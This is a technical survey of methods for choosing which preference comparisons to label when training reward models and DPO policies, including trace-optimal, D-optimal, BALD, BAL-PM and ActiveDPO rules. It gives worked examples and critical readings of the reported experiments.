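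The third step shows that no training method can avoid this dependence on the trace. It uses the Van Trees inequality, which limits how accurately any method can estimate parameters from a given amount of information. For every policy trained on n labels from the design D, the shortfall averaged over a range of possible values of θ* is at least another constant times the average trace, divided by n.

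Σ_D does not include the label variance, p(1 − p). The proof bounds this variance above by 1/4, its largest possible value, and below by its value at the widest possible reward gap. These limits go into the constants, which can be large. For log-linear policies, C grows with the inverse square of the smallest variance. If gaps can reach 4, the smallest variance is 0.018, and the upper bound is about 200 times what it would be if both responses were equally likely to win every comparison. The upper and lower bounds therefore depend on the same trace but may differ greatly in size.

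In the one-parameter example, a rule based on Σ_D would rank pairs by z² alone and put z = 4 ahead of z = 2.4, although a label at z = 4 carries less information. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* likewise objects that earlier designs that left out label variance are not guaranteed to be optimal. Leaving it out is harmless when judges like all the options equally, because every p is then 0.5 and the Bradley-Terry information matrix reduces to that of a linear model (*Optimal 2ᴷ Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions*, 2019). It matters more in a pool with many wide reward gaps.

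A practical rule can't use θ* either, because the labels are collected to estimate it. Han and colleagues substitute θ₀, the parameters of the reference policy. They prove that the traces at θ₀ and θ* differ by at most a factor K, which depends on the distance between θ₀ and θ*, and that the resulting design has a trace at most K² times the smallest possible. If K is 2, the trace could be four times the minimum. The substitution is reasonable because the KL penalty keeps the best policy close to the reference policy, though a small β weakens this effect.

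The formula also shows why random on-policy pairs are hard to beat. If both responses are independent samples from a log-linear reference policy, the average of d dᵀ is twice the covariance of the features, so Σ_D = 2β²I(θ₀). The trace at θ₀ is then the number of directions divided by 2β², whatever the weights are. Random pairs from the policy already differ most in the directions that affect it most. To do better, a design must find pairs that are unusually far apart or move some labels from the directions with the largest weights to directions with smaller ones.

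### One budget, two sets of weights

An invented example with two directions shows how the goals conflict. Let direction 1 be correctness and direction 2 be tone, and suppose that each label informs only one of them and is equally informative in either. A share q of the labels goes to direction 1. The variance of each estimate is inversely proportional to its number of labels, so the weighted error, in units of 1/n, is

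w₁/q + w₂/(1 − q)

which is smallest at q = √w₁/(√w₁ + √w₂).

The held-out comparisons come from many different models and vary equally in correctness and tone, so the classifier's weights are both 1. The policy's own responses to a prompt vary three times as widely in correctness as in tone. Covariance measures squared variation, so the policy's weights are 9 for correctness and 1 for tone.

| Share of labels on direction 1 | Classification error (weights 1 and 1) | Policy error (weights 9 and 1) |
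|---|---|---|
| 0.5, best for the classifier | 4 | 20 |
| 0.75, best for the policy | 5.33 | 16 |

Moving from the even split to the uneven one cuts the policy error by a fifth and raises the classification error by a third. Since both errors shrink in proportion to 1/n, matching the uneven split's policy error would take 25% more labels with the even split, and matching the even split's classification error would take 33% more with the uneven split. D-optimal design maximises q(1 − q), so it selects the even split regardless of the weights. It matches the classifier's optimum here only because the classifier's weights are equal.

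With two directions, the best split can at most halve the error of an even split, however uneven the weights are. With k directions, the best allocation can divide the error by at most k, and it approaches that limit only if nearly all the weight lies on one direction. A language model has a great many directions, so the gain could be large, but its size depends on how uneven the weights are.

The conflict also shrinks when the classifier's test comparisons are pairs of the policy's own responses. If the reward gaps within those pairs are small, H_p is nearly proportional to I(θ*), so the same design suits both goals. This is consistent with the difference Razin and colleagues found between a policy's own responses and a public dataset.

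### How the policy-weighted design performed

Han and colleagues began with artificial problems whose true reward was known. In the simplest, a policy was a list of probabilities for a fixed set of items. The reference policy gave the items very uneven probabilities, and their true rewards were close together. Han and colleagues compared four designs: the ideal one based on θ*, the practical one based on θ₀, uniform sampling of pairs, and sampling items in proportion to their probability under the reference policy. The first two, both trace-based, had almost identical, small shortfalls. Uniform sampling needed more labels to match them, and sampling by reference probability hardly improved as labels were added. A second problem, with prompts and a log-linear policy, gave much the same ranking.

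The rewards in the first problem were close, so p was near 0.5 throughout, where leaving out label variance does the least harm. It is harder to explain why the probability-weighted method failed, since its sampling roughly matches Σ_D to the policy's own weights. It probably failed because the bound holds only for large n. When a few items have most of the probability, the rest may receive no labels for a long time.

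The tests on language models required approximations. Han and colleagues represented each response by the reference model's hidden state at its last token and fitted a linear approximation to the model's log-probabilities. They used these to estimate I(θ₀) and optimise the design weights, then sampled comparisons according to those weights.

One test used GPT-2-large to write film reviews in the style of the IMDb website, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. The first version tested the choice of prompts. The rule chose 175 of 1,000 prompts, each with one pair of responses, while the baseline took the first 175. The second version tested the choice of responses. Each of 175 prompts had eight responses, and the rule chose one of the 28 possible pairs for each prompt, while the baseline compared the first two responses. The researchers trained policies at seven values of β and repeated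 the first version 30 times and the second 80 times, with fresh candidate pools. In both versions, the rule's pairs gave a better trade-off between sentiment reward and KL divergence than the baseline's. This is the firmest of the language-model results because the test was repeated so many times.

The other test used Pythia-2.8B and Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. The rule picked 50% of a pool of 160,800 pairs in one run and 60% in another. For 500 test prompts, GPT-4.1 compared the tuned policy's answers, sampled at three temperatures, with the responses that the dataset's human judges had preferred. The selected pairs gave a higher win rate at both budgets and all three temperatures. Two random halves of a pool share about half their comparisons, so there was limited room for a difference.

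The Anthropic-HH baseline took the first n pairs in the dataset, which is the same as random selection only if the dataset is in random order. If it isn't, a rule that samples from the whole pool may do better partly because it gets a better mix of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The test also used labels before any pairs were selected, because the researchers had trained the reference model on the preferred response from every pair in the training split. Both policies started from that model, and the selection features came from it, so the test doesn't fully simulate a team that has no labels yet.

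Han and colleagues did not compare their method with another active rule in either language-model test. Their baselines were arbitrary pairs, so the gain could have come from weighting directions by how much the policy uses them, or just from choosing pairs with large and varied feature differences, as a D-optimal rule would. Running a D-optimal rule on the same features would separate the two explanations. Han and colleagues also did not report how well the tuned models classified held-out preferences, so their experiments don't test the trade-off in the two-direction example.

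### When the policy cannot express the true reward

The theorem assumes realisability, meaning that some setting of the parameters gives exactly the best policy π*. The design then affects only how fast the estimate approaches θ*. If no setting gives π* exactly, the design can also change which value the estimate approaches.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* shows that, with unlimited clean labels, DPO chooses the implicit reward that minimises the mismatch between true and predicted win probabilities, summed over pairs and weighted by how often each pair was compared. If the policy can express the true reward, the mismatch is zero for every pair and the weights don't matter. If it can't, DPO fits the frequently compared pairs well at the expense of the others. In the paper's three-response example, a lopsided collection made the policy favour the wrong response. One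 can calculate that, with five comparisons of each other pair, this happens once responses 1 and 3 have been compared more than 18 times. Adding labels in the same proportions does not correct the error.

The trace rule would avoid that trap. Responses 1 and 2 differ most in the policy's only feature, so the rule would use every label on that pair, and DPO would put them in the right order. The rule is not guaranteed to avoid such traps in general. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that, without realisability, the parameters that fit preferences best may produce a poorer policy, and that ruling this out requires a further condition on the training objective. The IMDb result is mildly reassuring, because the selected pairs still helped even though a real network satisfies the assumptions only approximately.

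The other main assumption is coverage, which means the design must include pairs that differ in every direction the labels could inform. If a prompt's responses fall into two groups and no label compares one group with the other, the labels can't show which group is better, however many there are. The pseudoinverse makes this problem easy to miss because it drops the uninformed direction instead of counting its error as infinite. In the two-direction example, sending every label to direction 1 therefore gives a trace of 9, which looks better than the optimum of 16. Han and colleagues avoid this in the language-model experiments by adding a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix before inverting it. With the value they use for Anthropic-HH, 0.001, the same design would have a trace of about 1,009.

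They also assume that, for each direction, every prompt has two candidate responses that differ along it. The Anthropic-HH pool has only two responses per prompt, and their difference covers one of the 128 directions the researchers kept, so covering all the directions requires many prompts. The number of labels the upper bound requires also grows with the number of parameters, and Pythia-2.8B has 2.8 billion parameters but received fewer than 100,000 labels. At that scale, the trace is a plausible way to rank pairs, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

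## Selecting comparisons to classify preferences better

The simplest selection rules use only the reward model's prediction for a pair. More complex rules also account for how reliable that prediction is, whether the batch already contains similar pairs, and whether another label could change which response the model ranks first.

### Label entropy

If a reward model gives A a probability p of beating B, the entropy of the label, in bits, is

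H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is 1 when p is 0.5, 0.47 when p is 0.9 and 0.08 when p is 0.99. The rule computes the entropy of every pair in the candidate pool and sends the judge the pairs with the highest entropy, whose predictions are closest to 50%. It needs only one reward model and almost no extra computation.

A prediction of 50% can have two causes. The model may have been trained on too few relevant labels to predict which response people prefer, in which case another label helps. Or people may be evenly split, in which case the prediction is already correct and another label is equally likely to favor either response. The entropy is 1 bit in both cases, so selecting pairs by highest entropy also uses labels on pairs where people disagree.

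*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) traces the rule to statisticians' work on regression problems in which every measurement is equally noisy, so the noise doesn't affect the ranking of candidates. In classification, the noise varies from case to case, and the rule keeps selecting the noisiest cases.

The same problem appears in human preference data. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of a selection procedure on human judgements of summaries. One version scored pairs by total uncertainty about the label, and the other by epistemic uncertainty alone. The model trained on pairs selected by epistemic uncertainty predicted held-out labels substantially better.

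### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble can separate the two causes, because its members tend to agree where the labels settle the matter and to disagree where they don't. The score that Houlsby and colleagues proposed is

score = H(average of the members' p) − average of the members' H(p)

The first term is the total uncertainty about the label, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which member was right.

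Suppose two members predict 0.1 and 0.9 for one pair. Their average is 0.5, so the first term is 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is 0.47, so the score is 0.53. For another pair, both members predict 0.5, so both terms are 1 and the score is 0. Label entropy would rank the two pairs equally because the average prediction is 0.5 for both.

The 0.53 bits are also the expected reduction in uncertainty about the model from labelling the pair. Before labelling, the two members are equally credible, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If A wins, Bayes' rule gives 90% credibility to the member that predicted 0.9, and if B wins, it gives 90% to the other. Either way, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. The expected reduction is the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters. Computing it directly would require updating the model for both possible answers to every candidate pair. Houlsby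 and colleagues showed that the formula above gives the same number from the current model's predictions, and named the method BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement).

Unlike a count of votes, the score also depends on how far apart the members' predictions are. Members that predict 0.1 and 0.9 favour different responses, and so do members that predict 0.49 and 0.51, but the score in the second case is only 0.0003.

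Houlsby and colleagues used a Gaussian process instead of an ensemble. It estimates each pair's reward gap and gives a standard deviation for that estimate. The variance of the gap is the variance of A's reward plus that of B's, minus twice their covariance. Two near-identical responses have highly correlated rewards, so the variance of their gap is small and the rule tends not to select them. The values below come from the paper's closed-form approximation, in which A wins with probability Φ(gap), where Φ is the normal distribution function.

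| Predicted gap | Standard deviation of the gap | Label entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.005 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.38 |

The first two pairs have the highest label entropy, although labelling the first would teach the model almost nothing. The last pair has the highest mutual information. The model favours A there, but its estimate is so uncertain that B could easily be better.

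For a model with normally distributed uncertainty, maximising mutual information amounts to D-optimal design, so it also selects comparisons without regard to what the model will be used for.

BALD has a poor record with language models. Melo and colleagues report that Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving first tried it on preference data in 2022 and found no benefit over random selection. Melo and colleagues also found none when they tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with base models of 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters. They blame inaccurate uncertainty estimates and the way BALD fills a batch.

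### Why batches fill up with near-duplicates

BALD assumes that the developer retrains the model after every label. That is too slow with language models, so projects usually collect hundreds of labels per round. Taking the highest-scoring pairs from one ranking can produce redundant labels, because similar pairs get similar scores and the first label may already provide most of the information the others would.

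Suppose an ensemble has four equally credible members. On pair X, the first two predict 0.1 and the last two predict 0.9. On pair Y, the first and third predict 0.1 and the others predict 0.9. Each pair scores 0.53 bits. Labelling both X and Y yields 1.06 bits, because the two pairs split the members differently. Labelling X and a near-copy of X yields only 0.74 bits, but adding the individual scores gives 1.06 for that batch too.

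Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, tested BALD on images of handwritten digits, with three slightly different copies of each image in the pool. When selecting ten images at a time, BALD did worse than random selection. Their method instead scores the batch as a whole by the mutual information between all its labels and the parameters. It builds the batch by repeatedly adding the item that raises this joint score most, which guarantees at least 63% of the best possible joint score. On the ordinary digits, without copies, it typically needed 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 250 for BALD.

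The joint score takes a lot of computation because a batch of b preference comparisons has 2ᵇ possible sets of answers. Kirsch and colleagues therefore calculated it exactly for only about the first four items and estimated it by sampling after that. Melo and colleagues consider even this method impractical for language models.

### BAL-PM: adding variety of prompts

The rule that Melo and colleagues proposed, BAL-PM, gets variety more cheaply. Its score for a comparison is

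score = U + β · E

where U is the mutual information from an ensemble and E measures how much the prompt would add to the variety of the prompts already chosen. The ensemble consists of small networks on top of a frozen language model, which turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers once, before selection starts.

E comes from an estimate of the entropy of the chosen prompts:

E = log D − ψ(n + 1)/d

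D is twice the distance from the prompt to its k-th nearest neighbour among all prompts, labelled or not, and n is the number of chosen comparisons whose prompts are no farther away than that neighbour. ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm, and d is a setting. A prompt in a sparsely populated region therefore starts with a high score, which falls with each neighbour chosen. With β = 0.01 and d = 1, the values Melo and colleagues used, ten chosen neighbours lower the score by 0.029. That equals the mutual information, in natural-log units, of a pair on which two ensemble members predict 0.38 and 0.62. Only the counts n change as the batch fills, so updating the scores takes little computation.

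The researchers tested the rule on human labels for summaries of Reddit posts. Their pool contained about 92,000 comparisons but only about 14,000 different prompts. They collected 320 labels per round, up to 24,000 in all, and repeated the experiment five times. They then measured log-likelihood on 50,719 other Reddit comparisons and on 2,284 comparisons of news summaries, a kind of text not in the pool.

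In these 2024 results, BAL-PM needed about 33% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same log-likelihood on the Reddit comparisons, and about 68% fewer on the news comparisons. The reduction on Reddit was 31–33% for all three base model sizes. Nearly all of BAL-PM's batches contained 320 different prompts. Only about 70% of the prompts in BALD's batches were unique, and the same prompt sometimes appeared more than ten times in one batch. Removing either U or E made BAL-PM's results worse.

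These percentages need careful interpretation because, when extra labels improve the score slowly, a small advantage in log-likelihood translates into a large saving in labels. The Reddit log-likelihoods in the comparison range only from about −0.63 to −0.61, while a model that always predicts 50% scores −0.69. The pool also held six or seven comparisons per prompt, which favors a rule that avoids repeated prompts. The gain might be smaller in a pool with one comparison per prompt.

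The savings in labels also exclude the separate validation set of 33,083 labelled comparisons that Melo and colleagues used to decide when to stop training and to choose settings such as β. That set is larger than the 24,000 comparisons the rule selected, and a team starting without labels would have to use a much smaller one.

### D-optimal selection on the last layer

Varied prompts can still produce similar differences between responses. *Active Reward Modeling* (Shen and colleagues, ICML) applies D-optimal design, which maximises the determinant of the information matrix, directly to those differences. A language model converts each prompt and response into an embedding, a fixed list of numbers. A small network with three hidden layers turns the embedding into a reward, and its last hidden layer supplies the features for the matrix. One version of the rule also adds the information from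 earlier labels. The researchers retrain the whole network after each batch, so the features change from round to round even though the embeddings don't.

Checking every possible batch is impossible, so they use a shortcut. They start with every candidate in the batch, calculate for each pair how fast the determinant would fall if that pair had slightly less weight, and keep the pairs with the largest effect. This derivative ranks pairs by p(1 − p) · dᵀM⁻¹d, where d is the pair's feature difference and M is the information matrix of all the candidates. Two copies of an unusual pair get the same high score, so the shortcut loses some of the determinant's protection against duplicates. This may partly explain why the rule worked better with smaller batches, although smaller batches also meant more frequent retraining.

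The experiments used prompts from Anthropic-HH, three language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B) and batches of 125 to 1,000 comparisons. In each round, the rules chose from 20,000 random candidates covering 500 prompts. Shen and colleagues compared eight methods:

- random selection
- label entropy
- the largest predicted reward gap
- BatchBALD
- the determinant without the p(1 − p) factor
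- a coreset rule, which looks for a small set of pairs that can stand in for the whole pool
- the two D-optimal rules, with and without earlier labels

Each trained reward model ranked 500 responses to the same prompt and was scored on how good its ranking and its top choice were. The two D-optimal rules did best on both measures, and their results varied less between runs than those of the other methods. Their advantage over the determinant without the label variance, p(1 − p), suggests that including it helps, which is consistent with the theory.

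The labels came from existing reward models, not people, and the researchers measured ranking quality across many responses rather than accuracy on held-out human comparisons.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

Shen and colleagues also let the rules pair responses to different prompts. This improved labelling efficiency in most of their tests, with the largest gains for label entropy. A likely reason is that two responses to one prompt are often tied because they are nearly the same. Responses to different prompts can be tied and still differ in many features, which makes those ties much more informative.

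Comparing responses to different prompts is harder for a human judge than comparing responses to the same prompt. Suppose one user asks how to boil an egg and gets a flawless answer, while another asks about a tax dispute and gets a useful answer that omits a deadline. The judge has to read both prompts, assess each answer against its own prompt, and decide which answer is better. That requires a common scale for every task, including a way to weigh a perfect answer to an easy question against a partial answer to a hard one. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a single reward scale across prompts. Their automatic judge had one because it gives every response a number. People might be slower or less consistent, which could cancel the gain.

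Some of the information in each of these labels is about how average reward differs between prompts, which a model doesn't need in order to rank responses to the same prompt. The labels also don't fit the ordinary DPO loss, because the term β · log Z(x) cancels only when both responses answer the same prompt.

### Pairs whose order is still in doubt

D-optimal design tries to estimate the parameters accurately, but accuracy depends only on the sign of each predicted gap. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, build a rule around this difference. They freeze a language model, use it to compute features, and train only a linear reward head, meaning a weighted sum of those features. For each pair, the head gives a predicted gap and a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the order is settled with high confidence and further labels on that pair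 add little. Their score is

score = half-width of the interval − |predicted gap|

and the rule labels the pair with the highest score. Three invented pairs show how it differs from simpler rules.

| Pair | Predicted gap | Half-width | Interval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 to 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.2 | −0.15 to 0.25 | 0.15 |

A rule that picks the widest interval selects pair 1, although its order is already clear. A rule that picks the smallest predicted gap, which is equivalent to picking the highest label entropy, selects pair 3, a near-tie whose gap the model already estimates precisely. Zhao and Jun's rule selects pair 2.

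They illustrate the possible saving with an artificial problem in which each of k pairs depends on its own parameter. The true gap is 1 for every pair except the hardest, where it is a small number ε. The widest-interval rule keeps labelling every pair until the hardest pair is settled, which takes on the order of k/ε² labels. The new rule drops the easy pairs early and takes on the order of k + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. The example favours the new rule because a label on one pair gives no information about the others.

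Zhao and Jun's main guarantee belongs to a second, more complicated algorithm. It starts with a set of labels spread widely over the features. In each later round it calculates which labels would best narrow the intervals of the unsettled pairs, collects them, and drops the pairs whose order has become clear. Finally it collects a fresh set of labels on all the comparisons it chose and fits the reward model to those alone, because the confidence intervals are valid only for comparisons chosen without looking at their labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting model orders every pair in the pool correctly. The main term in the number of labels required is

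ρ* = the smallest achievable value, over all designs, of the largest (variance of the estimated gap) / (true gap)²

The variance here is per label, so ρ* is large when some pairs are both close and hard to estimate. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for every method with the same guarantee. If no true gap exceeds 4, ρ* is at most about seven times the corresponding quantity in that bound, which leaves limited room for improvement apart from constants, logarithms and the algorithm's other terms.

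The guarantee assumes that the features can express the true reward, that there are no exact ties, and that judges can label the same comparison repeatedly with independent errors. It also requires ordering every pair correctly, including near-ties, which take many labels to order and add little to a model's measured accuracy. Getting the order right raises the chance of matching a held-out label from 45% to 55% for a pair with a true reward gap of 0.2, and from 12% to 88% for a gap of 2.

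Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on human labels from Anthropic-HH, with features from the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. They collected 50 labels per round and averaged the results over 50 runs. Selecting with the rule consistently gave higher accuracy on held-out comparisons than five other methods: random selection, the smallest predicted gap, the widest interval, D-optimal selection and selective sampling. Selective sampling goes through the pool in random order and takes the first pair whose lower confidence limit falls below a threshold.

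D-optimal selection did well early and then stalled, while the smallest-gap rule started slowly and nearly caught up with the new rule. This makes sense because the model needs to learn about many directions early on, and later most of its remaining mistakes are on pairs with small predicted gaps. Shen and colleagues' finding that D-optimal rules beat label entropy may therefore depend partly on how many labels a project collects.

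A second test used the trained reward heads to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models were used to evaluate the choices. The new rule did better than all five competitors under both evaluation models at all three labelling budgets, though some confidence intervals included zero. Its advantage was largest over selective sampling and smaller over D-optimal selection. Zhao and Jun express each advantage as a percentage of the competitor's own gain over choosing a response at random. If the competitor gains 0.10 points and the new rule 0.12, they report a 20% improvement, so a small difference can look large when the competitor barely improves on random choice.

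Selective sampling performed worse despite an unfair advantage. Zhao and Jun defined every feature difference as the preferred response's features minus the rejected one's, so a low confidence limit partly indicated that the model's prediction differed from the label. A real project wouldn't have that information before paying for the label.

They tested the more complicated algorithm only on artificial data, with 100 pairs and 15 features. At budgets of 10,048 and 20,000 labels, it settled the order of more pairs than any competitor, according to an approximate confidence test. The larger budget is 200 labels per pair, far more than anyone would buy for a real collection. The smallest-gap rule did much worse than the others because it concentrated on 40 hard pairs that all depended on the same direction and neglected the rest. To save labels, the tested version of the algorithm reused its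 adaptively collected labels, so the formal guarantee does not cover it.

### Frozen features, early estimates and test sets

All three of these recent methods represent text with a language model that stays frozen while the labels come in. This makes retraining fast and isolates the effect of selection, but it also limits the selection rule to differences that the frozen features capture. If the features barely capture sarcasm, for example, two responses that differ only in sarcasm look almost identical, and the rule is unlikely to select that pair. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule depends on informative embeddings. Melo and colleagues warn of a related problem, in which nonsensical prompts scattered across the feature space look novel and are therefore selected for labeling. Training a whole language model on the chosen comparisons also changes the features, so comparisons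 chosen using the frozen features may no longer be the most informative.

Uncertainty estimates are least reliable at the start, when they have the most influence over which labels to collect. BAL-PM's first ensemble is trained on only 320 labels. Its prompt term needs no labels and contributes most in the early rounds, which limits the harm from unreliable estimates. Formal confidence intervals don't solve the problem either. Zhao and Jun's intervals rely on a theorem that requires every labelled comparison to have a small variance relative to the total information. With 15 features, 100 distinct pairs and a 5% chance of error, one can calculate that this condition requires at least about 132,000 labels. At realistic budgets, the intervals can be used to rank pairs but don't reliably bound the true gap.

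The test set has to be a random sample that the selection rule did not influence. Suppose a reward model is right on 90% of easy comparisons and 55% of close ones, and 80% of the comparisons it will be used on are easy. Its true accuracy is 83%. If the rule mostly chooses close pairs, so that 80% of the labelled comparisons are close, testing on a held-out portion of them gives 62%. If two rules were each tested on their own selections, the test sets would also differ, so their scores couldn't be compared. Zhao and Jun avoid these problems by splitting the data at random before selection starts, and Melo and colleagues by using the dataset's existing test split. A project that starts without labels has to set aside part of its labelling budget for randomly chosen test comparisons.

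## Selecting comparisons to produce better text

A DPO policy gives every response an implicit reward, so it can supply a selection score without a separate reward model. This score changes as the policy is tuned, and it reflects what the model still has to learn.

### Large gaps in implicit reward

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, proposed an early rule of this type, with one score for prompts and another for pairs. The prompt score is the entropy of the policy's responses, estimated from N sampled responses:

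entropy(x) ≈ −(1/N) · Σ log π(yₙ | x)

A prompt scores high when the policy spreads its probability over many different responses. The pair score is the size of the predicted gap in implicit reward r:

gap(x, A, B) = | r(x, A) − r(x, B) |

The full rule applies the two scores in turn. In an experiment on summarising Reddit posts, the researchers drew 8,192 random prompts, estimated each prompt's entropy from eight responses, and kept the 2,048 prompts with the highest entropy. The policy wrote two responses to each, and GPT-4 labelled the 128 pairs with the largest gaps. The researchers then retrained the policy from its starting point on all the labels collected so far and repeated the cycle.

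The DPO gradient multiplies each comparison's update by σ(loser's implicit reward − winner's implicit reward). When the predicted gap is 2, this weight is 0.88 if the policy had the order wrong and 0.12 if it had the order right. A tied pair always gets 0.5. Muldrew and colleagues therefore chose the pairs with the largest gaps, although the policy was already confident about them, to find those it had in the wrong order. They found many when they examined the selected pairs afterwards.

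These weights alone don't justify the rule, because the average weight on pairs with a gap of 2 exceeds 0.5 only if the policy is wrong about more than half of them. Another possible explanation is that a large predicted gap usually means the two responses differ a lot, and the information in a label grows with the square of that difference. The experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

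The researchers tested the rule on two policies of about 0.8 billion parameters, one that wrote positive completions of film reviews and one that summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the reviews with those of the starting model and the summaries with human-written ones. The win rates below are averages over nine runs, with standard errors of at most about one percentage point.

| Task and number of labels | Random | Entropy | Gap | Entropy, then gap |
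|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews, 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries, 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries, 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

The rules showed no clear difference after the first 128 labels. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and the gap rule cannot rank the pairs. Muldrew and colleagues recommended using the gap alone because entropy helped inconsistently and required extra sampling.

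Papers that use this rule as a baseline don't always describe it the same way. *CoAct* (2026) describes it as selecting the pairs with the lowest certainty, which is the reverse of the original.

### Scores built from gradients

The gap measures only how strongly the policy currently ranks a pair. Rules based on the gradient of the implicit reward take into account how much a label would change the policy and whether earlier labels have already provided the same information.

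*Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) linearises the DPO objective at the last layer of the policy's network. Under this approximation, the gap in implicit reward between two responses is a weighted sum of the differences in their features, so D-optimal design applies to the policy much as it does to a reward model. The paper gives one algorithm for collecting new labels and another for filtering comparisons that are already labelled.

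They prove that the errors in the estimated logits, which σ turns into win probabilities, shrink as labels accumulate. Zhao and Jun describe this as a worst-case guarantee. It concerns how accurately the policy predicts preferences and does not directly bound the quality of the text. Unlike the trace criterion of Han and colleagues, D-optimal design also has no term for how much each direction matters to the policy's responses.

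*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients from the language model's layers instead of features from the last layer. Each round has five steps.

1. The current policy writes three responses to each of 1,000 random prompts, which makes 3,000 possible pairs.
2. For each response, the researchers compute the gradient of the implicit reward with respect to a small set of added parameters (LoRA). They compress the gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection and scale it to length 1.
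3. For each pair, g is the difference between the two gradients. The pair's score is √(gᵀV⁻¹g), where V is the sum of g gᵀ over the comparisons selected so far.
4. The rule selects the pair with the highest score, adds its g gᵀ to V and scores the remaining pairs again, until it has 50.
5. The judge labels the 50 pairs, and DPO updates the policy.

Updating V within the batch discourages duplicates, as in D-optimal design.

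An error bound justifies the score. With probability at least 1 − δ, every pair satisfies

|predicted gap − true gap| ≤ ν · score + ε

where ν depends on the number of rounds and on the assumptions, and the score here is a rescaled version of the one in step 3. A low score therefore means that the predicted gap is close to the true one. A high score means that it could be far off, so the rule sends those pairs to the judge.

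The proof uses the fact that a very wide neural network changes so little during training that it behaves almost like a linear model whose features are the network's gradients. Confidence intervals for linear models then apply, with ε covering the approximation error. ε shrinks roughly as the network's width to the power −1/6, so halving it takes a network about 64 times as wide.

The bound also assumes that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, that true rewards lie between −1 and 1, and that the network is fully connected. Language models are transformers, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that one of the two results they would need has not been proved for transformers. Scaling to length 1 is also a practical addition, which stops response length from distorting the score, although the paper contradicts itself on whether long or short responses would otherwise be favored. The bound is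 therefore a reason to try the score, but whether it works has to be judged from the experiments.

The score weights the accuracy of the gap equally for every candidate pair. It still indirectly favours comparisons that help improve the policy, because the candidates are the policy's own responses.

Calculating the score takes a lot of computation. Each round requires a forward and a backward pass through the language model for 3,000 responses, or 60 responses per label, and V has 67 million entries. The gap rule requires only forward passes. The extra computation is easy to justify when an expert provides the labels, but less so when another language model does.

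Lin and colleagues tested the rule with Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on Reddit summaries and on WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to questions. Public reward models trained on human preferences supplied the labels and scored the tuned policies' responses to 100 prompts. ActiveDPO's policies generally received the highest average rewards, though in one setting their advantage almost disappeared by the last round. They also generally had the highest win rates against the starting model in the last few rounds. Since the same reward model supplied the labels and the scores, these results don't show whether people would notice the improvement.

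The gap rule worked well on Gemma but did worse than random selection on Llama-2, where it did well in the first round and badly later. Lin and colleagues suggest that the implicit reward often misranks pairs with large gaps while it is inaccurate, but ranks most of them correctly once it has improved. Their explanation is consistent with the DPO weights, since a correctly ranked pair with a large gap produces only a small update.

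Another experiment tested whether the best comparisons depend on the model. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B on separate halves of a dataset, then trained both with DPO on each of three sets of comparisons. The set that gave one copy its highest win rate gave the other its lowest. Comparisons selected for one policy may therefore work poorly for another, even when both started from the same model.

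### Choosing the prompt as well as the pair

A rule that ranks pairs from many prompts in one list also chooses which prompts receive labels. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, study how much this choice can matter. Their rule scores a pair by

uncertainty = √(dᵀH⁻¹d)

where d is the difference between the two responses' features and H is the information matrix of the labels so far, plus a small constant on the diagonal. It finds the most uncertain pair for each prompt, then labels the pair from the prompt where that uncertainty is greatest. After T labels, the final policy answers each prompt with the response that has the highest estimated reward.

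Das and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss in true reward on the worst prompt. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many labels. They assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features, though they relax these assumptions in an appendix. The guarantee is for a policy that always picks the response with the highest estimated reward, and it doesn't directly cover a policy tuned by DPO or PPO with a KL penalty.

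They also construct a case in which random prompts fail. Every prompt has two responses, A and B, and A is always better. On all prompts but one, the responses differ only in feature 1. On the remaining prompt, A is worse on feature 1 but makes up for it on feature 2. A project that labels 1,000 random prompts out of 100,000 will almost certainly miss the unusual one, so it gets no information about feature 2 and picks B on that prompt. With these numbers, the proof gives at least a 98% chance of that mistake, which lowers the reward by 11.5 units.

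The mistake in this example would matter little in a typical project. It affects one prompt in 100,000, so the average loss is about 0.0001 units, and the KL-regularised objective J, which averages over prompts, would barely change. Active prompt selection matters more when a rare failure does serious harm, for example on medical questions, or when the unusual prompts are a substantial minority.

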